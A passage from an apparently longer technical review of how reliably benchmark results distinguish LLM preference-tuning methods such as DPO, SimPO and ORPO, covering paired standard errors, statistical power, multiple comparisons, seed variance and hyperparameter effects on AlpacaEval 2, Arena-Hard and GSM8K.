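$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts. If both methods have the same error, pairing multiplies the error of the gap by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by 29%. Anyone who has the individual verdicts can skip the correlation: subtract the scores prompt by prompt and apply the first formula to the differences.

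Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how many prompts pairing saves, using 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of tasks with right answers. The unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5 between the two models' scores. The correlation might be higher for two methods that start from the same SFT model, since their models may do well on the same prompts. But pairing cannot cancel the random variation in sampled answers and verdicts, which is large in open-ended chat.

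One swap in the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues shows what the formulas can settle. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and with a version of ORPO that, like DPO, starts from an SFT model. ORPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO leads on Arena-Hard:

| Benchmark | ORPO (%) | DPO (%) | Gap (points) | Unpaired error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.1 | 23.4 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
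| Arena-Hard | 15.3 | 17.5 | 2.2 | 1.26 | 1.7 |

The published standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are 0.84 and 0.85 points. For Arena-Hard, the paper gives 95% intervals of roughly ±1.7 and ±1.8 points, which divided by 1.96 give standard errors of about 0.9. Neither gap reaches two standard errors, so the unpaired analysis cannot establish which method is better on either benchmark.

Pairing the two methods' scores by prompt might change the conclusion for Arena-Hard, but probably not for AlpacaEval 2. DPO's lead on Arena-Hard would reach two standard errors if the correlation between the paired scores were about 0.25, whereas ORPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 would need a correlation above 0.9. At most, this reversal could plausibly show that DPO is better on Arena-Hard, with no detectable difference on AlpacaEval 2.

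Even the Arena-Hard intervals look narrow. They imply a standard error of 0.9 points, but a score of 16% on 500 plain wins and losses would have one of 1.6. Graded verdicts account for some of the difference, but counting Arena-Hard's two verdicts per prompt as independent would also make the intervals too small. Miller gives the same warning about pooling several answers to one question. With the standard errors for plain wins and losses, DPO's lead would shrink to 0.9 standard errors before any adjustment for pairing.

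### Swaps that noise produces by itself

Suppose that method A really is better than method B on both benchmarks. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that each benchmark puts them in the right order. The benchmarks disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. If their errors are independent, the chance of a swap is

$$P(\text{swap}) = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

A benchmark gets the order right when its noise does not reverse the true gap. If the true gap is $z$ standard errors and the noise is roughly normal, the probability of this is $p = \Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A gap of zero gives $p = 0.5$ and a swap half of the time. With gaps of one standard error on both benchmarks, $p$ is 0.84 and the chance of a swap is 27%. With gaps of two standard errors, $p$ is 0.98 and the chance falls to about 4%.

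The formula is equivalent to $\tfrac12 - 2(p_1-\tfrac12)(p_2-\tfrac12)$, so if either benchmark orders the methods at random, the chance of a swap is 50% however precise the other one is. A gap of two standard errors on one benchmark and half a standard error on the other still gives a 32% chance of a swap. A swap is therefore unsurprising when AlpacaEval 2 barely separates the methods, even if one has a large lead on Arena-Hard.

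Second, noise cannot push the expected swap rate above 50% as long as both benchmarks share the same true order. The pooled rate in the SimPO table was 27%, which is exactly the rate expected if every true gap were one standard error. The real gaps vary, so the match is partly luck, but chance alone could explain a rate of this size. The 57% rate in the Mistral-Instruct setup is above the limit. A single table can exceed 50% by chance because its pairs share methods, but the reversal among seven close methods in that setup makes chance an unlikely explanation.

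A reader needs stronger evidence than a swap in order to show that two benchmarks really favour different methods. One possible test compares the gaps. In the example above, the ORPO-minus-DPO gap is +0.7 points on one benchmark and −2.2 on the other. The difference is 2.9 points with an unpaired standard error of 1.7, so again 1.7 standard errors. Even a clear difference between the gaps would show only that DPO's advantage is larger on Arena-Hard, and DPO might still be the better method on both benchmarks. Showing a true reversal requires gaps with opposite signs, each clearly different from zero.

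### How many prompts a two-point gap needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. An observed gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that line 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, 2.80 in total. Writing $\sigma_D^2$ for the variance of the difference between two methods on one prompt and $\delta$ for the true gap, the number of prompts must be at least

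$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Take an error of 1.2 points per method at 805 prompts, about what Gorbatovski and colleagues report for raw win rates. Unpaired, $\sigma_D^2$ is $805 \times 2 \times 1.2^2$, or about 2,320 squared points, and a gap of two points needs roughly 4,500 prompts. A correlation of 0.5 brings that down to about 2,300, still almost three times the size of AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate has a smaller error, 0.85 points, so it would need about 2,300 prompts unpaired and half as many with the same correlation. Miller's own example, a three-point gap under somewhat different assumptions, comes out at 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it includes the covariance term.)

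The formula can also be solved for the smallest gap that a benchmark can detect with 80% power. For raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, that gap is 4.8 points in an unpaired comparison and 3.4 points in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5. Many gaps in the published tables are smaller.

Underpowered comparisons miss real differences, and their significant results can also mislead. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned language-processing researchers in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that such results tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its sign. If one method is truly better by one point on AlpacaEval 2 and the unpaired standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, only gaps above 3.3 points count as significant. Any significant result in the right direction is therefore more than three times the true gap. The test reaches significance about 9%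 of the time, and about one in 17 of those results favours the wrong method. When papers report only the significant comparisons, the published gaps are inflated.

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards print a resolution ratio beside each gap, which is the number of prompts in the benchmark divided by the number needed to resolve a gap of that size. For the ORPO and DPO swap, the unpaired ratios are 0.04 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.39 on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 would need about 18,000 prompts to resolve the gap of 0.7 points. The ratio contains the same information as the usual significance test, and a low value doesn't show that two methods are equal. But requiring a ratio of at least 1 is stricter than requiring significance at the 5% level. On the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions just passed one version of a 5% test, but their ratio was only about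 one half.

### Nine methods at once

If all nine methods in the SimPO table were equally good, testing each of the 36 pairs at the 5% level would still produce an average of 1.8 significant differences per benchmark. The chance of at least one is about 57%, assuming the methods' scores have equal and independent errors. The pairs are not independent, because each method appears in eight of them. If they were, the chance would be 84%.

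Rankings are just as easy to over-read. The highest and lowest of nine draws from the same normal distribution are about three standard deviations apart on average. With a standard error of 0.85 points, the length-controlled win rates of nine identical methods would therefore spread over about 2.5 points, and the table would rank the methods even though none was better than another.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 36 pairs, a gap must then exceed 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, and detecting a two-point gap in raw win rate with 80% power takes about 9,500 unpaired prompts instead of 4,500. Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the clearest gap, relaxes it slightly for each subsequent gap, and stops at the first one that fails. An author who tests only whether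 a new method beats each of eight older ones has to correct for just eight tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 2.7 standard errors.

The two widest swaps in the SimPO table are both in Mistral-Instruct, where CPO trails DPO by 3.0 points and R-DPO by 3.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but leads them by more than six on Arena-Hard. If the standard errors resemble those of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the Arena-Hard gaps exceed four standard errors and remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. The AlpacaEval 2 gaps are 2.5 and 2.9 standard errors when the scores are treated as unpaired, so they pass the ordinary test but fail the Bonferroni one, though modest correlations between paired scores would be enough for both to pass. These swaps are the best candidates in the table for a real reversal, at least between the checkpoints. Meng and colleagues published standard deviations and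 intervals in an appendix and called them reasonable, but these describe individual scores, so readers must work out which of the 36 gaps are significant.

### Small and related sets of prompts

All of this relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, did not fix the problem.

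The normal approximation is worst near 0 and 100%. A model that loses on all 80 prompts gets a standard error of zero, as if its true win rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this, or a Bayesian interval. For zero wins out of 80, the Wilson interval is 0 to 4.6%. For four wins, it is 2.0% to 12.2%, while the normal approximation gives 0.2% to 9.8%. For paired comparisons on small sets, they found that every non-Bayesian method they tried produced intervals that contained the true value much less often than stated.

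Another option for paired wins and losses is McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard choice. It ignores prompts on which both methods win or both lose. If two methods differ on ten of 80 prompts and split them seven to three, one leads by five points, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time. The split would have to be nine to one, a lead of ten points, to be significant at the 5% level.

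MT-Bench has 80 questions and reports average grades, so neither the Wilson interval nor McNemar's test fits it directly. The size of the error is a bigger problem than the shape of the distribution. If the difference between two methods' grades had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions (an assumed figure), the paired standard error of the average gap would be 0.17, and two standard errors would be 0.34. All nine methods in the Mistral-Instruct setup are within 0.4 points of each other.

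The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. Each MT-Bench question has two turns, and a model that misreads the first will often fail the second. Survey statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. It equals $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same source. Two turns with a correlation of 0.5 would make the standard error 22% larger than it would be for 160 independent grades. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a far stronger effect in a maths benchmark built from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

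AlpacaEval 2 has this problem if its results are used to support a claim about instructions in general. Its 805 prompts come from only five older data sets, so an error estimate that treats the prompts as independent may be far too small. If the claim is only about that particular mix of data sets, the sources are fixed and add no error. Kotawala faced a similar choice with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Among the ten best models, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent, and six were unresolved when he grouped them by subject.

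### Which noise can make two benchmarks disagree

More prompts reduce only some kinds of error. The gap that benchmark $b$ measures between methods A and B can be split up as

$$d_b = \Delta + I_b + (u_A - u_B) + (v_{A,b} - v_{B,b}) + e_b$$

The average advantage of A over B across benchmarks is $\Delta$, and the method-by-benchmark interaction $I_b$ is A's lasting extra advantage on benchmark $b$. The next two terms come from training seeds, which can make a checkpoint better or worse on every benchmark ($u$) or only on benchmark $b$ ($v$). The last term, $e_b$, is the noise from the choice of prompts, the sampled answers and the judge's reruns. An error calculated from the individual verdicts does not include $u$ or $v$, but it already includes all three parts of $e_b$, so adding judge noise to it would count that noise twice.

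Two benchmarks in one paper usually score the same checkpoints. Subtracting one gap from the other then removes everything they share:

$$d_1 - d_2 = (I_1 - I_2) + (v_{A,1} - v_{B,1}) - (v_{A,2} - v_{B,2}) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

The terms $\Delta$ and $u$ have disappeared, so a seed effect common to both benchmarks cannot by itself make them disagree, although it may bring two methods' scores so close together that prompt noise does. When two papers each train their own checkpoints, seed effects alone can make their results disagree. Suppose that seeds move every checkpoint's scores by a standard deviation of one point, equally on all benchmarks, and that one method is better by 1.4 points on average. With unlimited prompts, two benchmarks in the same paper would always agree, but two papers would report opposite orders 27% of the time.

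| Source of variation | What reduces it | Can it cause a swap between two benchmarks in one paper? | Can it make two papers disagree on the same benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, average difference | Nothing, it is the quantity of interest | No | No |
| Seed, same effect on all benchmarks | More training runs | No | Yes |
| Seed, effect on one benchmark | More training runs | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of prompts | More prompts | Yes | No, the prompts are the same |
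| Sampled answers | More answers or prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Judge rerun | More verdicts or prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Method-by-benchmark interaction | Nothing, it is lasting | Yes | No |

The choice of judge is another large source of error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how much of the variation in judged scores comes from systems, prompts, judges and their combinations. If some judges consistently favour certain systems, adding prompts does not reduce the error from using a single judge. In Anand's experiment with pairwise verdicts, the smallest gap detectable with one judge was 9.8 points on 805 prompts and 10.1 points on 500. His variance estimates imply that unlimited prompts would lower this only to about 9.2 points, and that adding a second judge would help much more. Of 53 win-rate improvements he collected from published papers, 37 were below the one-judge threshold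 for their number of prompts.

Those thresholds are for the demanding claim that the order would hold with another judge. For claims about one named judge, the same estimates imply thresholds of about three points on 805 prompts and four on 500, close to the errors derived above. Anand's thresholds correspond to two standard errors, without the extra margin for 80% power. The judge component is also uncertain. It is based on 11 systems, 19 prompts and four judges, and his estimates from different subsets would put the limit anywhere from 5 to 13 points. The systems were finished models from different generations, and judges may disagree less about two checkpoints trained from the same SFT model.

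Readers cannot estimate the size of the judge component from an ordinary results table. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that when one judge grades every answer under one set of instructions, its errors cannot be separated from the other components. Estimating them requires other judges, other instructions or answers with known grades. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard share a judge in the SimPO table, which probably made them agree more than two benchmarks with different judges would.

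Training seeds raise the same difficulty. With one checkpoint per method, a lasting interaction $I_b$ and a seed's effect on a single benchmark $v$ produce identical data. Adding prompts cannot separate them, which requires training each method several times with different seeds.

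## Repeated and controlled training runs: seeds, settings and the loss function

Retraining a model with the same method but different seeds shows how much the method's score varies by chance. Training many methods on the same model, data and code, with equal effort spent tuning each one's settings, comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss function. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but seldom together.

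### The same method, trained again

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper about collecting preference data with fewer annotations, reports in an appendix how much scores on AlpacaEval 2, a judge benchmark, vary between training runs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with DPO on five different seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Five runs on a single seed had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so repeating a seed gave about as much variation as changing it. Runs with the same seed can differ because processors working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding differences can grow during training.

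In the same appendix, SimPO and IPO varied far more. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) adds three-seed results for SimPO and for its own method, GAPO. GAPO is related to SimPO and gives less weight to preference pairs whose margin shrinks under a small harmful change to the model's weights.

| Method and model | Runs | What changed | Standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
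| DPO, Llama 8B | 5 | Seed | 0.6 |
| DPO, Llama 8B | 5 | Nothing | 0.8 |
| SimPO, Llama 8B | 5 | Seed | 3.6 |
| IPO, Llama 8B | 5 | Seed | 3.6 |
| SimPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | Seed | 1.4 |
| GAPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | Seed | 0.7 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. An estimate of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from 0.4 to 1.7, and an estimate of 3.6 with one from 2.2 to 10. These ranges don't overlap, so the SimPO and IPO runs really were less repeatable than the DPO runs. The loss may not be the reason, though, because a model that moves further from its starting point has more room to vary. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.8 points over the starting model, while SimPO and IPO raised it by 27 and 30, which probably means that the training data differed.

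If two methods have one run each and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points, the gap between them must exceed 1.7 points to pass the usual two-standard-error test. The gap must exceed 3.9 points if the standard deviation is 1.4, and about 10 points if it is 3.6. The three SimPO runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 30.4%, 30.9% and 33.0%, a range of 2.6 points. In the SimPO table, seven methods lie within 3.5 points of each other on that model, so retraining them could easily change their order.

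Whether seeds can also make two benchmarks disagree depends on whether a run that scores high on one benchmark tends to score high on the others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* offers indirect evidence, because it reports averages over AlpacaEval 2 and three benchmarks without a preference judge: GSM8K (grade-school maths), IFEval (checkable instructions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The standard deviation of SimPO's average would be about 1.0 points if seeds affected the four benchmarks independently, and about 1.55 if they moved all four together. The reported figure is 1.5, so SimPO's better runs seem to have been better on all four benchmarks. Such a shared effect cannot by itself make two benchmarks in the same paper rank methods differently. For IPO, the reported figure lies between the values expected in the two cases, and the four benchmarks do not include Arena-Hard.

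Overall scores can also understate the variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning with exact answers, two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on the questions with four events to reconstruct. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, a fixed benchmark and greedy decoding, and found a spread about twice the sampling error that evaluations usually report. DPO may be steadier than most methods. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which used three seeds, DPO's scores for agreement with political positions varied less than SFT's on all three models.

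"Several seeds" does not always mean several training runs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for DPO and competing methods over five seeds, but the seeds only changed the sampled answers, so the intervals don't include variation from training. Even when the models are retrained, a consistent winner across a few runs is weak evidence on its own. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of hiding private information in preference data before KTO training, and one leads on all three seeds, by 0.82 points on average. If the two were equally good, one or the other would still lead on all three seeds a quarter of the time.

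### One setting can outweigh the choice of method

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, proposed adjusting DPO's $\beta$ automatically during training, and to show why this matters they trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO at five fixed values:

| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 17.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

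The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 6.8% before any preference tuning, so DPO at the highest $\beta$ did not improve it. This is because, under the DPO loss, a large $\beta$ makes a pair almost stop affecting the model once the model has changed slightly. The weight of a pair in each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$. When $m$ is 5, this factor is 0.49 if $\beta$ is 0.01 but 0.02 if $\beta$ is 0.8.

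When Qu and colleagues compared eleven preference-tuning methods on the same model, only six of the 55 pairs differed by more than the 12.6-point drop from 19.2% to 6.6%. SimPO scored 19.7%, half a point above DPO's 19.2% at its best setting. If they had left DPO's setting at 0.1, SimPO would have appeared to lead by 11 points.

These are single runs at one learning rate, and a higher $\beta$ might do better with a different rate. Someone who tuned both would lose less than the table suggests. But many comparisons don't tune $\beta$ at all. Gorbatovski and colleagues make this criticism of *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. Adding benchmarks does not fix a comparison in which one method had an unsuitable setting.

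### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods using the same procedure. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, trained SFT models on UltraChat, and then trained those models on UltraFeedback with each method. For each method, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates and reported the best result.

ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) had to change to fit this protocol. They normally combine the SFT loss and the preference loss in one stage and have no $\beta$, so the researchers moved SFT into a separate first stage and added a $\beta$. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. In the main setup, tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

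What then separated the methods was whether the loss compares the two answers or treats each one on its own. Let $s(y)$ be the score that a method gives an answer, such as DPO's log-ratio or ORPO's log-odds. The simplest losses of each type are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pointwise}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

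The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while the pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down regardless of the gap. With $\beta = 1$, a chosen score of 3 and a rejected score of 1, the pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes neither their order nor the gap, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.13, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63, so pointwise training favors the shift.

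DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods. The researchers classify ASFT, NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (anchored preference optimization) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) as pointwise, though Cal-DPO is a mixture because its loss also contains a DPO-like comparison. On the 8B model, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%.

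A permutation test measures how likely such a clean separation would be by chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight methods "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise". If the labels were unrelated to the scores, each labelling would be equally likely to produce the largest difference between group averages. When all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, the actual labelling produces the largest difference, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. All three scores at 8B (raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard) reach this value, the lowest possible with two groups of four.

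The three scores come from the same checkpoints, so they are not three separate confirmations. The Mistral 7B results are better confirmation. The researchers added that model to see whether the Llama result would transfer, and every pairwise method again beat every pointwise method on all three scores. They also averaged each method's three best settings on the 8B model, and the pairwise and pointwise groups remained separate, which makes a single lucky run per method an unlikely explanation.

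The 3B results are mixed, with overlapping intervals. When the 3B model was trained on an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, had the highest. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt. In their account, the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and on very hard ones it learns too little with either type of loss for this to matter. They support the idea with small controlled experiments, but the evidence for both easy and very hard tasks comes from one 3B model.

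Within the pairwise group, the benchmarks still disagree about the best method. On Mistral 7B, IPO has the highest length-controlled win rate and SimPO the highest Arena-Hard score:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | IPO | 24.5 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IPO | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimPO | 27.7 | 21.5 |

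SimPO leads IPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral by more than four standard errors using the published intervals, or by 2.6 if each prompt counts as a plain win or loss. IPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is much less certain. The paper reports standard errors of 0.06 and 0.10 points for the two Mistral scores, which is implausible when those for the 8B model are about 0.8. If the Mistral errors are also 0.8, IPO leads by only 1.3 standard errors, and SimPO has the higher raw win rate. The benchmarks therefore still disagree after equal tuning, but only SimPO's Arena-Hard lead is well established. The disagreement is also absent from the SimPO table, where SimPO beats IPO on both benchmarks in every setup.

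### Twenty variants without a judge

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares training methods without a judge. Its main test is GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems have numerical answers that a program can check. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs made from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Of the roughly 240 runs, 100 compare DPO and 19 other losses on the 1.5B model, with five seeds per loss. The whole project cost about $705 in computing time, so repeated runs are affordable at this size.

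DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, but its lead over DPO was not significant (p = 0.013) after a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, which requires p < 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point.

The experiment is too small for that conclusion. Li states that five runs per method give 80% power to detect effects of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but the power at 0.8 standard deviations is about 20%. For 80% power, the effect must be about two standard deviations, or 4.6 points if both methods vary as much as DPO did. With the Bonferroni threshold, it must be about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly eight points. ORPO's uncorrected 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points above DPO, which does not suggest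 a negligible effect.

In a joint test of the published averages, however, the variance among the 18 losses other than the two worst, SimPO and AlphaPO, is about five times what the spread between runs would produce. If all 18 were equally good, a ratio that high would occur far less than once in a thousand experiments. Some of these losses probably do differ on GSM8K, but five runs of each are too few to identify which ones beat DPO.

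These calculations assume that the five runs were different, but Li found a bug that casts doubt on this. The software had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds saw the same data in the same order. In the separate comparison of the main methods, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% on three supposedly different seeds. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was also identical on all five seeds, yet the table shows a spread in accuracy for each. The paper does not explain where that spread came from.

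After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. These are the most trustworthy results in the study:

| Seed | SFT (%) | IPO (%) | KTO (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 49.6 | 36.9 |
| 123 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| 456 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 41.1 |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods keep the same order on every seed. The exception is KTO and IPO, which swap places on seed 123. IPO beats DPO on every seed, by 2.7 to 3.8 points, so the effect again looks larger than one point.

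SimPO's last place is evidence against it with the $\beta$ Li used, but may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li writes that each variant used its published defaults, but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, and *Learning Where It Matters* follows them on Llama and Mistral. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer, its gaps are much smaller than DPO's and need a larger multiplier. With Li's margin of 0.5, a pair with no gap has a weight of 0.62. When the gap in average log-probability reaches 1, the weight falls to 0.12 if $\beta$ is 2.5 but only to 0.60 if it is 0.1. Training at 0.1 therefore keeps pushing apart answers that the model already separates well.

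### When model size or the task changes

The same SimPO setting came first on the 7B model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO, 80.2% for KTO and 76.4% for SFT. Nine of the ten pairwise rankings were the reverse of those at 1.5B. Li attributes this to model size, but the 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A check at 3B found little difference between LoRA and full training, but it is weak evidence because most 3B answers failed the format requirement and all the scores were below 20%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug, so each 7B score in effect comes from a single run.

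The answer format accounts for much of the reversal. The 7B scores above count an answer only if it follows the required format. Under a more flexible rule, which accepts the number elsewhere in the text, DPO ranks first with 85.0%, followed by IPO, KTO, SimPO (81.0%) and SFT. Among the four preference methods, five of six pairs reverse between 1.5B and 7B under the strict rule, but only two under the flexible one. Even on a benchmark without a judge, then, the ranking can change with the scoring rule alone.

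Li reports another reversal between GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. On the 1.5B model, SimPO ranks last of five methods on GSM8K and second on MATH, while SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, falls from first to fourth. But all five MATH scores lie between 26.5% and 27.0%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The GSM8K scores span 19 points, but the MATH scores are too close to rank the methods, so there is no reason to expect the two orders to match. The results better support Li's broader observation that training on GSM8K problems produced large differences on GSM8K and almost none on MATH or on three tests of general reasoning.

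### A larger sweep with fewer test prompts

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, used most of their computing for tuning. They did more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, on Reddit summaries and on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each algorithm and task, they tried three values for each of three settings, which gave 27 combinations. The text mentions 16 or 17 algorithms, but the results table lists 18. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, unlike the version in most of the studies above.

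The final test was much smaller than the search. A 7B model compared each tuned model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this judge is right about 70% of the time. They chose 200 prompts for 80% power, which is reasonable for testing whether a method beats the SFT model by ten points. But in an unpaired comparison, two methods with win rates near 65% would have to differ by about 13 points to be told apart. The test therefore cannot rank DPO, IPO, REINFORCE with a baseline (a simple reinforcement-learning method) and best-of-N cloning (which imitates the best of several sampled answers) on summaries. The first three each have a 69% win rate, and best-of-N cloning has 68%.

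IPO's win rate falls 18 points between the summaries and the conversations, to 51%, which takes it from joint second place to 13th of 18. DPO stays at 69%. IPO's fall is almost four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is an unlikely cause. Yet Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms. They report no repeated seeds, so IPO may be unsuited to the conversations, or its training run there may have gone badly.

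### How much of a lead survives

Three leads on AlpacaEval 2 can be followed from a less equal comparison to a more equal one:

| Lead, length-controlled | Before (points) | After (points) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over ORPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | −0.7 | ORPO also got a separate SFT stage |
| SimPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 0.5 | Another group trained both |
| GAPO over SimPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.1 | Three new seeds |

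Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's large advantage over the original ORPO disappeared once both methods started from the same kind of model. Meng and colleagues reported 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO, while Qu and colleagues, who broadly followed their recipe, got 19.7% and 19.2%. Both of these papers used one run per method, so seeds alone could account for the difference between their results.

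GAPO's lead held up much better. Its lowest score on the three new seeds, 33.9%, is above SimPO's highest, 33.0%. GAPO's average on the new seeds was 1.2 points below its score on the seed used to develop it, as one would expect if some of the original result was luck. But reseeding tests only for luck, and GAPO was also tuned more than SimPO. *Learning Where It Matters* reports AlpacaEval 2 scores for several values of GAPO's own settings on this model and uses the best of them, but it uses only one configuration for SimPO. Part of the three-point lead may come from that extra tuning.

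Repeated and controlled runs don't shrink published leads by a fixed proportion, but the size of a lead is a useful guide to its reliability. On AlpacaEval 2, a lead of one or two points between single checkpoints is weak evidence about the methods, even when both were carefully tuned. A three-point lead can persist across new seeds, and a much larger one can disappear once the older method is given the right $\beta$ or the SFT stage it lacked. In these experiments, the most repeatable difference between losses is the gap of about five points between pairwise and pointwise methods on Arena-Hard at 8B, which separates two groups of methods but doesn't identify a single best one.

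None of these studies reports results from several training seeds on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so they cannot show whether methods that rank differently on the two benchmarks would still do so after retraining.

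## Length and style: what changes when they are adjusted for

AlpacaEval 2 computes its raw and length-controlled win rates from the same verdicts on the same answers. We can therefore test whether answer length explains some of its disagreements with Arena-Hard, without retraining any models, by counting how often each win rate ranks two training methods in the opposite order from Arena-Hard. Any difference between the two counts must come from the length correction.

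### Why tuned models write more

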